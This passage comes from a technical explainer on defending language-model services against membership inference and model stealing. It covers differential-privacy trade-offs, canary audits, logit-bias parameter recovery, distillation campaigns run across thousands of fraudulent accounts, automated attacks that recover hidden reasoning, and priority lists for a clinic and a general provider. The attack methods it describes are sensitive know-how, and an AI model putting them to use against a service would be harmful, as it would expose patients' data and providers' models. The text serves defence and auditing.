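The amount of noise doesn't depend on the batch size, so averaging over a larger batch leaves less of it. VaultGemma, a language model Google trained from scratch with added noise, used batches of about 518,000 text sequences. With the same noise setting, a batch of 64 would leave about 8,000 times as much noise in the average. Google Research's *VaultGemma* announcement lists the drawbacks of private training as lower stability, much larger batches and more computation.

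Noor and colleagues measured the loss of quality in fine-tuning. They used the window-based membership attack and tested accuracy on MNLI, a task with three possible answers about how two sentences relate:

| Model | Attack's AUC: no defence | Clipping only | DP-SGD, $\varepsilon = 5$ | MNLI accuracy: no defence | Clipping only | DP-SGD, $\varepsilon = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.631 | 0.563 | 0.453 | 78.8% | 80.7% | 47.4% |
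| Gemma-2-2B | 0.738 | 0.706 | 0.497 | 86.5% | 86.3% | 73.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.514 | 0.528 | 0.492 | 74.6% | 78.3% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma-1B | 0.697 | 0.661 | 0.470 | 54.1% | 63.9% | 32.4% |

With DP-SGD, the attack did no better than guessing on any of the four models, and none of them produced an inserted value, even one that had 50 copies in the training data. Results were about the same at $\varepsilon = 3$ and $\varepsilon = 8$, so the tested attacks failed even at a privacy budget that formally guarantees very little. Stronger attacks or larger models might give a different result. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, private training also brought the attack on distilled students close to guessing, but the students improved less. The table shows that performance dropped sharply for the smaller models, and VaultGemma's accuracy fell to the level of random guessing.

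Private training can also make a model less truthful. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J-6B on Wikipedia articles newer than its original training data, then prompted it with titles to write articles. On AI topics, an automated checker found 37.7% of its claims correct without differential privacy, 33.8% with $\varepsilon = 16$ and 31.6% with $\varepsilon = 8$. The base model, which had never seen the articles, scored 32.9%. Human annotators found more unsupported claims in the private model's articles.

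Ramesh and colleagues suggest that the noise spreads probability over more tokens, so the model picks wrong ones more often. Perplexity, the usual quality measure, did not reveal the problem, and the private models often scored better on it. The clinic should therefore check the facts in its chatbot's answers directly, especially on dosage.

### What counts as one record

The guarantee covers one unit of data at a time, and the provider chooses the unit. VaultGemma's guarantee of $\varepsilon \le 2$ covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens. According to Google's technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and repeated sequences count as separate units.

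If someone's information appears in $k$ units, the budget for that person is $k\varepsilon$, and $\delta$ grows too. A person mentioned in two of VaultGemma's sequences has a budget of 4, which allows a true positive rate of up to 55% at a 1% false positive rate. With three sequences, the budget is 6 and the bound exceeds 100%. A fact found on hundreds of web pages has no meaningful protection.

The clinic could use each patient, rather than each document, as the unit of privacy by combining each patient's documents and clipping their total gradient. The guarantee would then cover everything in one patient's file. But there are fewer patients than documents, so the same $\varepsilon$ would reduce the model's quality more. The guarantee also wouldn't cover what a relative's file contains about the patient.

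A privacy guarantee also covers only the stage of training that used DP-SGD. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned VaultGemma without DP-SGD, it produced 45.8% of the values inserted 50 times, despite its private pre-training. Similarly, private fine-tuning does not protect the base model's training data.

### VaultGemma's memorisation and quality

Google trained VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model, on the same 13-trillion-token data mixture as its larger Gemma 2 model. To test for memorisation, Google took about a million training samples, gave the model 50 tokens from each and compared its continuation with the next 50. It found no exact or near matches, while every Gemma model trained without differential privacy had memorised a detectable amount.

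Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, argue that a random sample mostly contains texts that occur once, which models rarely memorise anyway. They tested 14,460 sequences that each occur at least five times in the Pile. VaultGemma completed 7.6% exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma-2-2B. Google hasn't published its training data, so the Pile is only a stand-in for it. The result is compatible with Google's because the differential privacy guarantee offers little protection for text that recurs often.

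The loss of quality from private pre-training is large:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B, not private | GPT-2 1.5B, not private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google estimates that privately trained models are about five years behind non-private ones. No larger open model trained privately from scratch appears to have followed VaultGemma in 2026, and both Ramesh and colleagues in September and Noor and colleagues in November used VaultGemma as their example of a model trained this way.

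Such a model also struggles to learn facts its owner wants it to learn. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts for 15 epochs. With $\varepsilon$ at 13 or below, it learned none of them, even those that appeared 60 times per epoch. Their datasets were tiny compared with VaultGemma's, and a larger dataset would dilute the noise more. The clinic's 20,000 documents are much closer in size to Ramesh and colleagues' datasets than to VaultGemma's.

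### Auditing with inserted records

A programming mistake can invalidate a privacy guarantee, and the cheaper defences never had one. The provider can test either kind by planting records of its own:

1. Write many test records that look like the real data but contain invented details.
2. Flip a coin for each one, and add it to the training data only on heads.
3. Train the model as usual.
4. Run membership inference on all the test records, and calculate the true and false positive rates.

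Rearranging the bound gives the smallest $\varepsilon$ that could explain the result:

$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{\mathrm{TPR}-\delta}{\mathrm{FPR}}$$

If the attack flags 30% of the inserted records and 1% of the others, $\varepsilon$ must be at least $\ln 30$, or about 3.4. If the clinic's software had reported $\varepsilon = 2$, and chance couldn't explain the difference, the software or its settings would be wrong. A low bound proves much less, because a better attack might have flagged more of the inserted records.

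Early audits measured the rates by training many models. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) describes how later researchers got enough evidence from one training run by inserting many independent records. The statistics are more complicated for a single run because the same model trains on all the inserted records.

The choice of test records matters. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) keeps only generated records whose endings have a perplexity between 28 and 110, a range that was effective in earlier experiments. *The Last Iterate Advantage* (2024) uses tokens that appear nowhere in the real data. Even good test records give a weak signal when the noise is strong, as *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) found on images with $\varepsilon = 1$.

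Inserted records can also reveal whether a model memorises secrets. *Provably Confidential Language Modelling* (2022) inserts sentences of the form "My ID is" followed by six random digits, 20 times each, then ranks all million possible numbers by how probable the model finds them. The *exposure* of a secret is

$$\log_2(\text{number of possible secrets}) - \log_2(\text{rank of the real one})$$

A secret that ranks first among a million candidates has an exposure of 19.93, and one that ranks in the middle has an exposure of 1. The clinic should insert each test record about as often as real details recur in its data, because inserting it 20 times would overstate the risk to a real number that appears once.

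Testing should also include trying to extract the inserted details. Among records that models had trained on, the window-based membership score barely predicted which values Noor and colleagues could extract (AUC 0.544).

### Why a private model can still be copied

The clinic's chatbot learned how to calculate an insulin dose from thousands of letters. Removing the applicant's letter would hardly change that ability, so differential privacy leaves it largely intact. The rival firm wants this kind of ability and can extract it by questioning the chatbot, whether or not training was private. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (2026) likewise states that differential privacy does not keep a model's function confidential. The calculation that reveals a model's width also still works, because private training doesn't change the structure of the last layer.

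Private training might nevertheless discourage theft by making the model worse. Liu and colleagues tested both attacks on small image classifiers trained with and without DP-SGD, with $\varepsilon$ between 5.1 and 9.6. In each cell of this table, the first figure is without DP-SGD and the second is with it:

| Images | Accuracy of membership inference | Target's accuracy on new images | Copy's agreement with target |
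|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities (CelebA) | 64.5% → 50.0% | 70.6% → 65.4% | 80.3% → 90.3% |
| Clothing (FMNIST) | 55.9% → 50.0% | 90.3% → 83.0% | 93.2% → 92.8% |
| Faces (UTKFace) | 62.6% → 50.0% | 81.8% → 69.8% | 90.7% → 84.5% |
| Animals and vehicles (STL10) | 77.4% → 50.1% | 51.6% → 34.7% | 66.3% → 50.1% |

Membership inference fell to the level of random guessing on every dataset. Copying the model became clearly harder only on the two datasets where the target model lost at least 12 points of accuracy. On the celebrity photographs, the private model was easier to copy than the ordinary one.

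Weakening a model makes it less valuable to its owner as well as to a thief. In the GPT-J experiment on AI topics with $\varepsilon = 8$, the fine-tuned model was no more accurate than the free base model, so rivals would have had no reason to copy it and customers no reason to pay for it. If the clinic's chatbot is still worth using after private training, it is also still worth stealing.

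## Limiting and monitoring what the interface gives away

After release, a provider can still decide what each request returns, who may send requests and how many. Changing these settings usually costs far less than retraining the model. The strongest membership tests need precise numbers from a few requests, while model stealing by distillation needs ordinary text from a great many.

### Log-probabilities and token bias

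| What the provider does | Effect on parameter recovery | Effect on membership inference | Effect on distillation from text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes log-probabilities and token bias | Blocks the known attack | Leaves only text-based tests, such as quizzes and completions | None |
| Shows the top few log-probabilities, without token bias | Blocks the known attack | Hides a text's least likely tokens | None |
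| Allows token bias, without log-probabilities | Makes it about 10 times as expensive | Makes exact losses very slow to obtain | None |
| Rounds log-probabilities or adds a little noise | Makes it harder, depending on the amount | Little on long texts | None |

Parameter recovery uses the token bias to reveal hidden logits, so the simplest fix that Carlini and colleagues propose is to remove it. However, some developers rely on it to keep outputs in a fixed format or to imitate fine-tuning. A block-list, which lets customers ban tokens but not promote them, preserves some of those uses and still prevents the attack. A provider can also offer both token bias and log probabilities but refuse requests that use them together, which makes the attack more expensive but doesn't stop it.

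Providers could also change the model itself. Carlini and colleagues suggest splitting the last layer in two, with a non-linear function in between and a middle layer wider than the vocabulary, so that the logits no longer reveal the model's width. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the final matrix would need more than 10 billion entries, compared with about 410 million normally for a model with a width of 4,096. Few providers would accept that increase in size.

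The provider can more cheaply make the model look wider than it is by adding columns to the last layer and feeding them random noise too weak to affect the answers. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small, whose width is 768, appear to have a width of 1,024. Neither change to the model would hinder the insurance investigator, because the probability of each token in the applicant's letter stays almost the same.

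Removing the token bias does hinder the investigator. Without it, if the interface shows only the five most likely tokens at each position, the investigator can read the probability of a common word in the letter but not of a street name or a misspelling. Scores such as Min-K% depend on those unlikely tokens. If the provider also removes the log-probabilities, the investigator has to rely on text-based tests. These can still work well on fine-tuned models, so providers of these models can't assume that hiding the log-probabilities is enough.

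None of these measures stops the rival firm from training its copy on the chatbot's answers, although the firm can no longer train on full probabilities.

### Rounding and noise

Rounding and noise affect parameter recovery more than membership inference. Large enough errors in the logits hide the drop in singular values that reveals a model's width.

Carlini and colleagues found that storing a model's parameters less precisely, which many providers do to save memory, did not create enough error to stop the attack. With Llama-7B's parameters stored in 8 or 4 bits, the attack found the same width with the same number of queries. A provider therefore has to add noise on purpose, and enough noise to stop the attack can make the log-probabilities less useful to customers. The noise should be the same whenever someone repeats a prompt, or an attacker could average it away.

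Membership scores average over tokens, which removes much of the noise without any repetition. If each token's log-probability has an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the error in the loss of a text with $n$ tokens is

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Rounding log-probabilities to one decimal place gives each an error of about 0.029. Averaged over a 200-token letter, the error in the loss is just 0.002. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to every token's log-probability changes the loss by about 0.035, less than a tenth of the 0.4 gap between members and non-members in the earlier LiRA example. That much noise would obscure the 0.022 gap that Banaei and colleagues measured after a single exposure, at least in a text of this length. Noise therefore helps most where the leak is small, and a fine-tuned model needs stronger protection.

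### Withholding the reasoning

Hiding or summarising a model's reasoning reduces what a rival can learn from each answer, but it also tells honest users less. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) warns that summaries can introduce false statements and obscure key steps, which erodes trust. In the earlier insulin example, the chatbot recommended 9 units, 6 for the meal and 3 for high blood sugar. A nurse who sees both steps can check them, but not if the summary says only "adjusted for carbohydrate and blood sugar".

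A model that works on a task over several requests needs its earlier reasoning. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI's service sends that reasoning to the customer's software in encrypted form, and the software sends it back with the next request. The provider therefore doesn't have to store the reasoning, but it must make sure that nobody can use the encrypted block anywhere else.

OpenAI tightened this protection in GPT-6.2, which it released on 17 November 2026. OKdiario reports that the service now ties the reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If someone rewrites an earlier message, the service discards the reasoning that followed. Older models with weaker protections can no longer read the reasoning. OpenAI also trains the model to refuse to reveal its reasoning while explaining its answers. Classifiers check what users send and what the model returns, including anything it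 passes to other tools.

Anthropic has introduced similar restrictions. The French technology site KultureGeek reports in *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* that only the organisation that made a request to Claude Sonnet 5.5 can use the resulting reasoning. API accounts opened since 31 August can no longer change some parts of the earlier context with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* adds that several developers had to rewrite their software as a result.

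Hiding a model's reasoning does little against membership inference. It removes one place where a memorised detail might appear, but quizzes and completion tests can still use the final answer.

### Altering outputs so that they teach less

Instead of hiding the reasoning, a provider can show a version that makes poor training data. *Antidistillation sampling* does this while the model is writing. The provider keeps a small *proxy student*, a stand-in for the thief's copy, and estimates how training on each possible next token would affect it. The service then adjusts the target's logits:

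$$z'_v = z_v + \lambda a_v, \qquad a_v = \big\langle \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta_P),\ \nabla \log P_{\theta_P}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \big\rangle$$

Here $z_v$ is the target's logit for token $v$, $\theta_P$ is the proxy student's parameters, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the proxy's loss on a task the provider wants to protect. The product in angle brackets is positive when training on $v$ would push the proxy's parameters in a direction that raises this loss. $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence.

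The toy model from the start shows the risk. Its logits for "insulin", "aspirin" and "rest" are 3, 2 and 0. Suppose the values of $a_v$ are −0.5, 1 and 0:

| Strength $\lambda$ | Probability of "insulin" | Probability of "aspirin" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.5% | 25.9% |
| 0.5 | 54.3% | 42.3% |
| 1 | 36.6% | 60.4% |

At full strength, the defence makes the token that is worse for the copy the most likely answer for the patient. A test of such a defence therefore has to report the target's accuracy as well as the copy's. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) also examines this trade-off.

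The two figures together can still miss damage to the reasoning. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that antidistillation sampling could produce malformed fragments or switch to another language when answering an English question, even when the final answer was correct. The paper calls this "anti-distillation hacking" and proposes a method meant to keep the reasoning readable. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) proposes a lighter defence that corrupts the style of the output.

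Another limit is that a thief can ignore altered probabilities and train on the labels instead. In experiments on image classifiers, *ADS-C* (2026) altered the returned probabilities without changing the top label. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs, copies trained on these probabilities lost 17.4 percentage points of accuracy. The unmodified defence had to reduce the target's own accuracy by 27.5 points to do as much damage to the copy. But copies trained on the unchanged labels were up to 29.7 points more accurate than those trained on the altered probabilities. In a text-only language service, the text takes the place of the label, so the provider can't protect it without changing what customers read.

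Attackers can also adapt to a defence, so defences need adaptive evaluations, the subject of *The Distillation Game* (2026). In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) reports that most defences that alter outputs, including paraphrasing and deliberate errors, are ineffective even against attackers who don't try to evade them. Reinforcement learning after distillation may also undo a defence's effect, as the title of *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) claims. OpenAI's study of exact reasoning traces gives that claim some support.

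Altering outputs is therefore a poor first choice, because it could worsen every customer's answers and a determined rival may be able to undo the protection.

### Rate limits, identity checks and linked accounts

Limiting each account's requests works only if the attacker has few accounts. At 1,000 requests a day, one account would need more than 35 years to make the 13 million exchanges Anthropic attributes to MiniMax, but 1,000 accounts would need 13 days.

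Recent traffic was spread even more thinly across accounts. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic found that Moonshot had relayed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of fewer than six requests per account per day, and no usable limit would block accounts that send so few.

Identity checks make each account harder to get. Anthropic said in February that it had strengthened these checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters exploited most. But resellers run networks of accounts and replace any that the provider closes. One such network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated customer traffic.

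Providers therefore look for signs that accounts are linked, such as a shared payment method, coordinated timing or nearly identical prompts. At the peak of the July campaign against OpenAI, the suspicious users sent only about four requests each. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI followed related prompt patterns and linked the activity to a cluster of more than 15,000 users. OpenAI now acts against whole networks and shares identifying details with other providers. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week.

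Correctly linking a group of accounts doesn't prove theft. The Frontier Model Forum notes that every distillation method it describes also has harmless uses. A company may ask for thousands of worked solutions to test its own product. Some customers pay for permission to distil, since OpenAI and others sell distillation tools, according to the think tank CNAS (2026). A provider needs to know which customers have that permission before its classifier starts blocking accounts.

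### Why monitoring misses a membership test

Model stealing does more harm as the attacker collects more answers, so a provider that detects it halfway through can still prevent much of the loss. A membership test on one person can take only a few dozen requests, and the harm is done once the attacker sees the result.

These requests also look ordinary. The investigator sends the applicant's letter and some similar letters about diabetes, which a clinic's chatbot would normally receive. The investigator uses only one account, so linking accounts wouldn't help detect the attack. The investigator would also finish before a monitoring system had collected enough requests to recognise a pattern.

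A limit that hinders model stealing may not affect membership inference. For example, the stealing attack by Carlini and colleagues needs many logits for the same prompt, so they suggest limiting how many times anyone may use the token bias on one prompt. This limit would never apply to an investigator who reconstructs a letter's loss to test for membership, because the investigator uses the bias at most once at each position, and each position counts as a new prompt.

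Monitoring does help against bulk searches. Someone who tests 10,000 letters to find a few patients leaves far more queries in the logs than someone who tests one, especially if each test involves a quiz or many sampled completions. A provider can also watch for accounts that repeatedly request probabilities for text they supply while generating almost nothing, although researchers who evaluate models do this too. To protect one person from one careful test, the provider has to reduce what each answer reveals or what the model retains from training.

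### What the providers' figures measure

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) says that early evidence suggests the company's new methods cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. Anthropic measured this itself, and KultureGeek notes that nobody has independently audited the result.

The range is wider than it looks, because a 90% cut leaves distillers with ten times as much data as a 99% cut. Anthropic's count of the reasoning tokens that distillers extract can include only the extraction it recognises, so the count would also fall if some distillers had learned to avoid detection. It also doesn't measure what a copy can still learn from ordinary answers, or whether the distillers moved to another company's model. According to Clubic, Anthropic admits that it doesn't know how long the protections will hold.

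Anthropic also reports a false positive rate below 0.1% for its safety system, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. If that rate applies to single requests, 10 million legitimate requests could produce up to 10,000 wrong flags. If distillers sent another 10,000 requests and the system caught 95% of them, it would make 9,500 correct flags, so at that upper limit more than half of all flags would be wrong.

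Wrong flags can cost customers money, because since 24 September Anthropic has charged for some of the requests it blocks, to make repeated attempts expensive. The company also says it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

OpenAI measured something different in November. It had automated attackers try to recover hidden reasoning, adapting their methods as they went:

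| Reasoning the attack sought | Success against GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | Success against GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

OKdiario says that six models carried out the attacks. Adaptive attackers make this a harder test than a fixed list of prompts, but OpenAI designed and ran it, and outsiders have not repeated it. Both the model and its safeguards also changed in the comparison, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

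Even at a low success rate, some attacks will get through if an attacker can easily make many attempts. If the rate of 0.2% applied to each request, 16,000 attempts would succeed about 32 times, compared with about 8,640 times at 54%. The safeguards on single requests lower the success rate and closing accounts lowers the number of attempts, so the two defenses support each other.

Neither company's figures concern membership inference. A provider could match both results and still let an investigator find out whether a patient's letter was in the training data.

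### The incentive and the resale of conversations

RAND, a non-profit research organisation, argues in *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil, even if they make distillation much more expensive or the copies much worse. It concludes that governments might need broader policy tools.

For example, if a campaign cost $1 million and developing the same skill independently cost $100 million, defences that made the campaign ten times as expensive would still leave a saving of $90 million. They would deter a small firm that couldn't raise $10 million and delay a large one, which may be enough if the provider releases a better model in the meantime. RAND's argument is about motives, so it doesn't contradict the drop in harvested data that Anthropic reports.

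The resale of conversations makes model stealing harder to detect. A proxy service that resells access to a model could keep the questions and answers that pass through it and sell them as training data. Rate limits, identity checks and classifiers would not catch the buyer, who would never send the provider a request. The questions would also be more varied than the repetitive prompts that expose many distillation campaigns, because they would come from real people with different needs.

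Moonshot's relayed requests show how such a collection could arise, although they don't prove that anyone sold one. A provider can close resellers' accounts and restrict resale in its contracts. Hiding the reasoning also makes any collection less valuable. Once a collection is on the market, only marks within the text, such as watermarks, can help trace it into a copied model. A sale may also harm the people who typed the questions, since they probably never agreed to have their conversations sold.

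### Where the protections conflict

Withholding log-probabilities hinders investigations of training data and model copying. A novelist who hid a random string in her web page can't test whether a model was trained on it, because that test needs the model's losses. Outside auditors have the same difficulty, as do providers who suspect a rival of copying their model, because dataset inference and tests with shadow models usually need the suspect model's probabilities.

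A provider can reduce this conflict by giving approved auditors a separate channel. The auditor would submit a collection of texts, such as a newspaper's articles and a matched set the provider could not have used, and receive one pooled result. If the provider also set a minimum collection size, the channel would be of little use for checking whether one patient's records were in the training data, because a pooled result reveals little about any single text. The auditor would still have to trust that the result came from the model the provider sells.

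Keeping logs to detect model stealing can weaken protection against membership inference. To catch a thief who uses many accounts, a provider has to compare requests from all its users, and Carlini and colleagues warn that pooling queries can present significant privacy risks. The clinic's log would contain patients' descriptions of their symptoms and medicines. Even a list of registered users would suggest who has diabetes, which is what the investigator wanted to know. If the clinic later trained a new chatbot on the logged questions, membership inference could reveal whether a particular question was among them.

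A provider can often detect attacks without keeping full conversations. Query counts, times, payment details and a coded fingerprint of each prompt's wording may be enough to link accounts, so the provider can delete the text after a few weeks. But it needs to keep its model's answers if it wants to prove later that a rival trained on them. Before setting a retention period, it has to decide whether losing that evidence would be worse than the loss of privacy if stored conversations leaked.

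### Two services, two orders of priority

The clinic's chatbot serves patients and staff. It learned from 20,000 private documents, and its base model is free to download. Its order of priority should be:

1. **Turn off log-probabilities and token bias.** Patients don't need them, and the strongest attacks on fine-tuned models do. Turning them off costs the clinic almost nothing.
2. **Test what the text still reveals.** Before release, the clinic should run quizzes and completion tests through the interface, using letters from the training data and letters it held back at random. If the tests pick out patients at a low false positive rate, the clinic has to return to training and remove records, make fewer passes or use differential privacy.
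3. **Admit only registered patients and staff, with a daily limit.** At 30 questions a day, the rival's 50,000 questions would take one account more than four years. The limit won't stop a membership test, but registration makes it harder for an insurer to get in.
4. **Keep short logs, and store them separately from medical records.** For the clinic, a leaked log would probably be worse than a copied chatbot.

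The clinic should not alter answers to hinder copying, because a wrong dose could injure someone. It should also show the steps of any dosage calculation so that staff can check them, even though this helps a rival copy the model.

The other service is a large general model that a company sells to thousands of businesses. The company trained it on web text, mostly in a single pass, and keeps its architecture secret. Rivals mainly want its skill at programming. Here the order should be different:

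1. **Remove token bias, or refuse requests that combine it with log-probabilities.** This protects the architecture cheaply. The company can still show the top few log-probabilities to customers who need them, since a model trained in one pass usually leaks little about any single text.
2. **Withhold the full reasoning and tie it to the account and conversation.** This reduces the value of every answer a thief collects, including answers that reach the thief through a reseller.
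3. **Link accounts, and check identities above a certain level of use.** Limits on single accounts will miss a distributed campaign. Starting the checks at a threshold spares small customers and keeps the company from collecting identity documents it doesn't need.
4. **Introduce classifiers gradually.** They should send cases to human reviewers until the company has measured the false positive rate on its own traffic. It should not charge for blocked requests until customers can appeal.
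5. **Watermark the outputs.** A watermark is the only measure here that could still provide evidence after someone has resold the conversations.
6. **Open a channel for auditors and rights-holders.** Writers whose work the company may have used need some way to check, and a controlled channel is safer than giving everyone exact probabilities.

If the company lets customers fine-tune the model on their own records, each fine-tuned version should follow the clinic's order instead.
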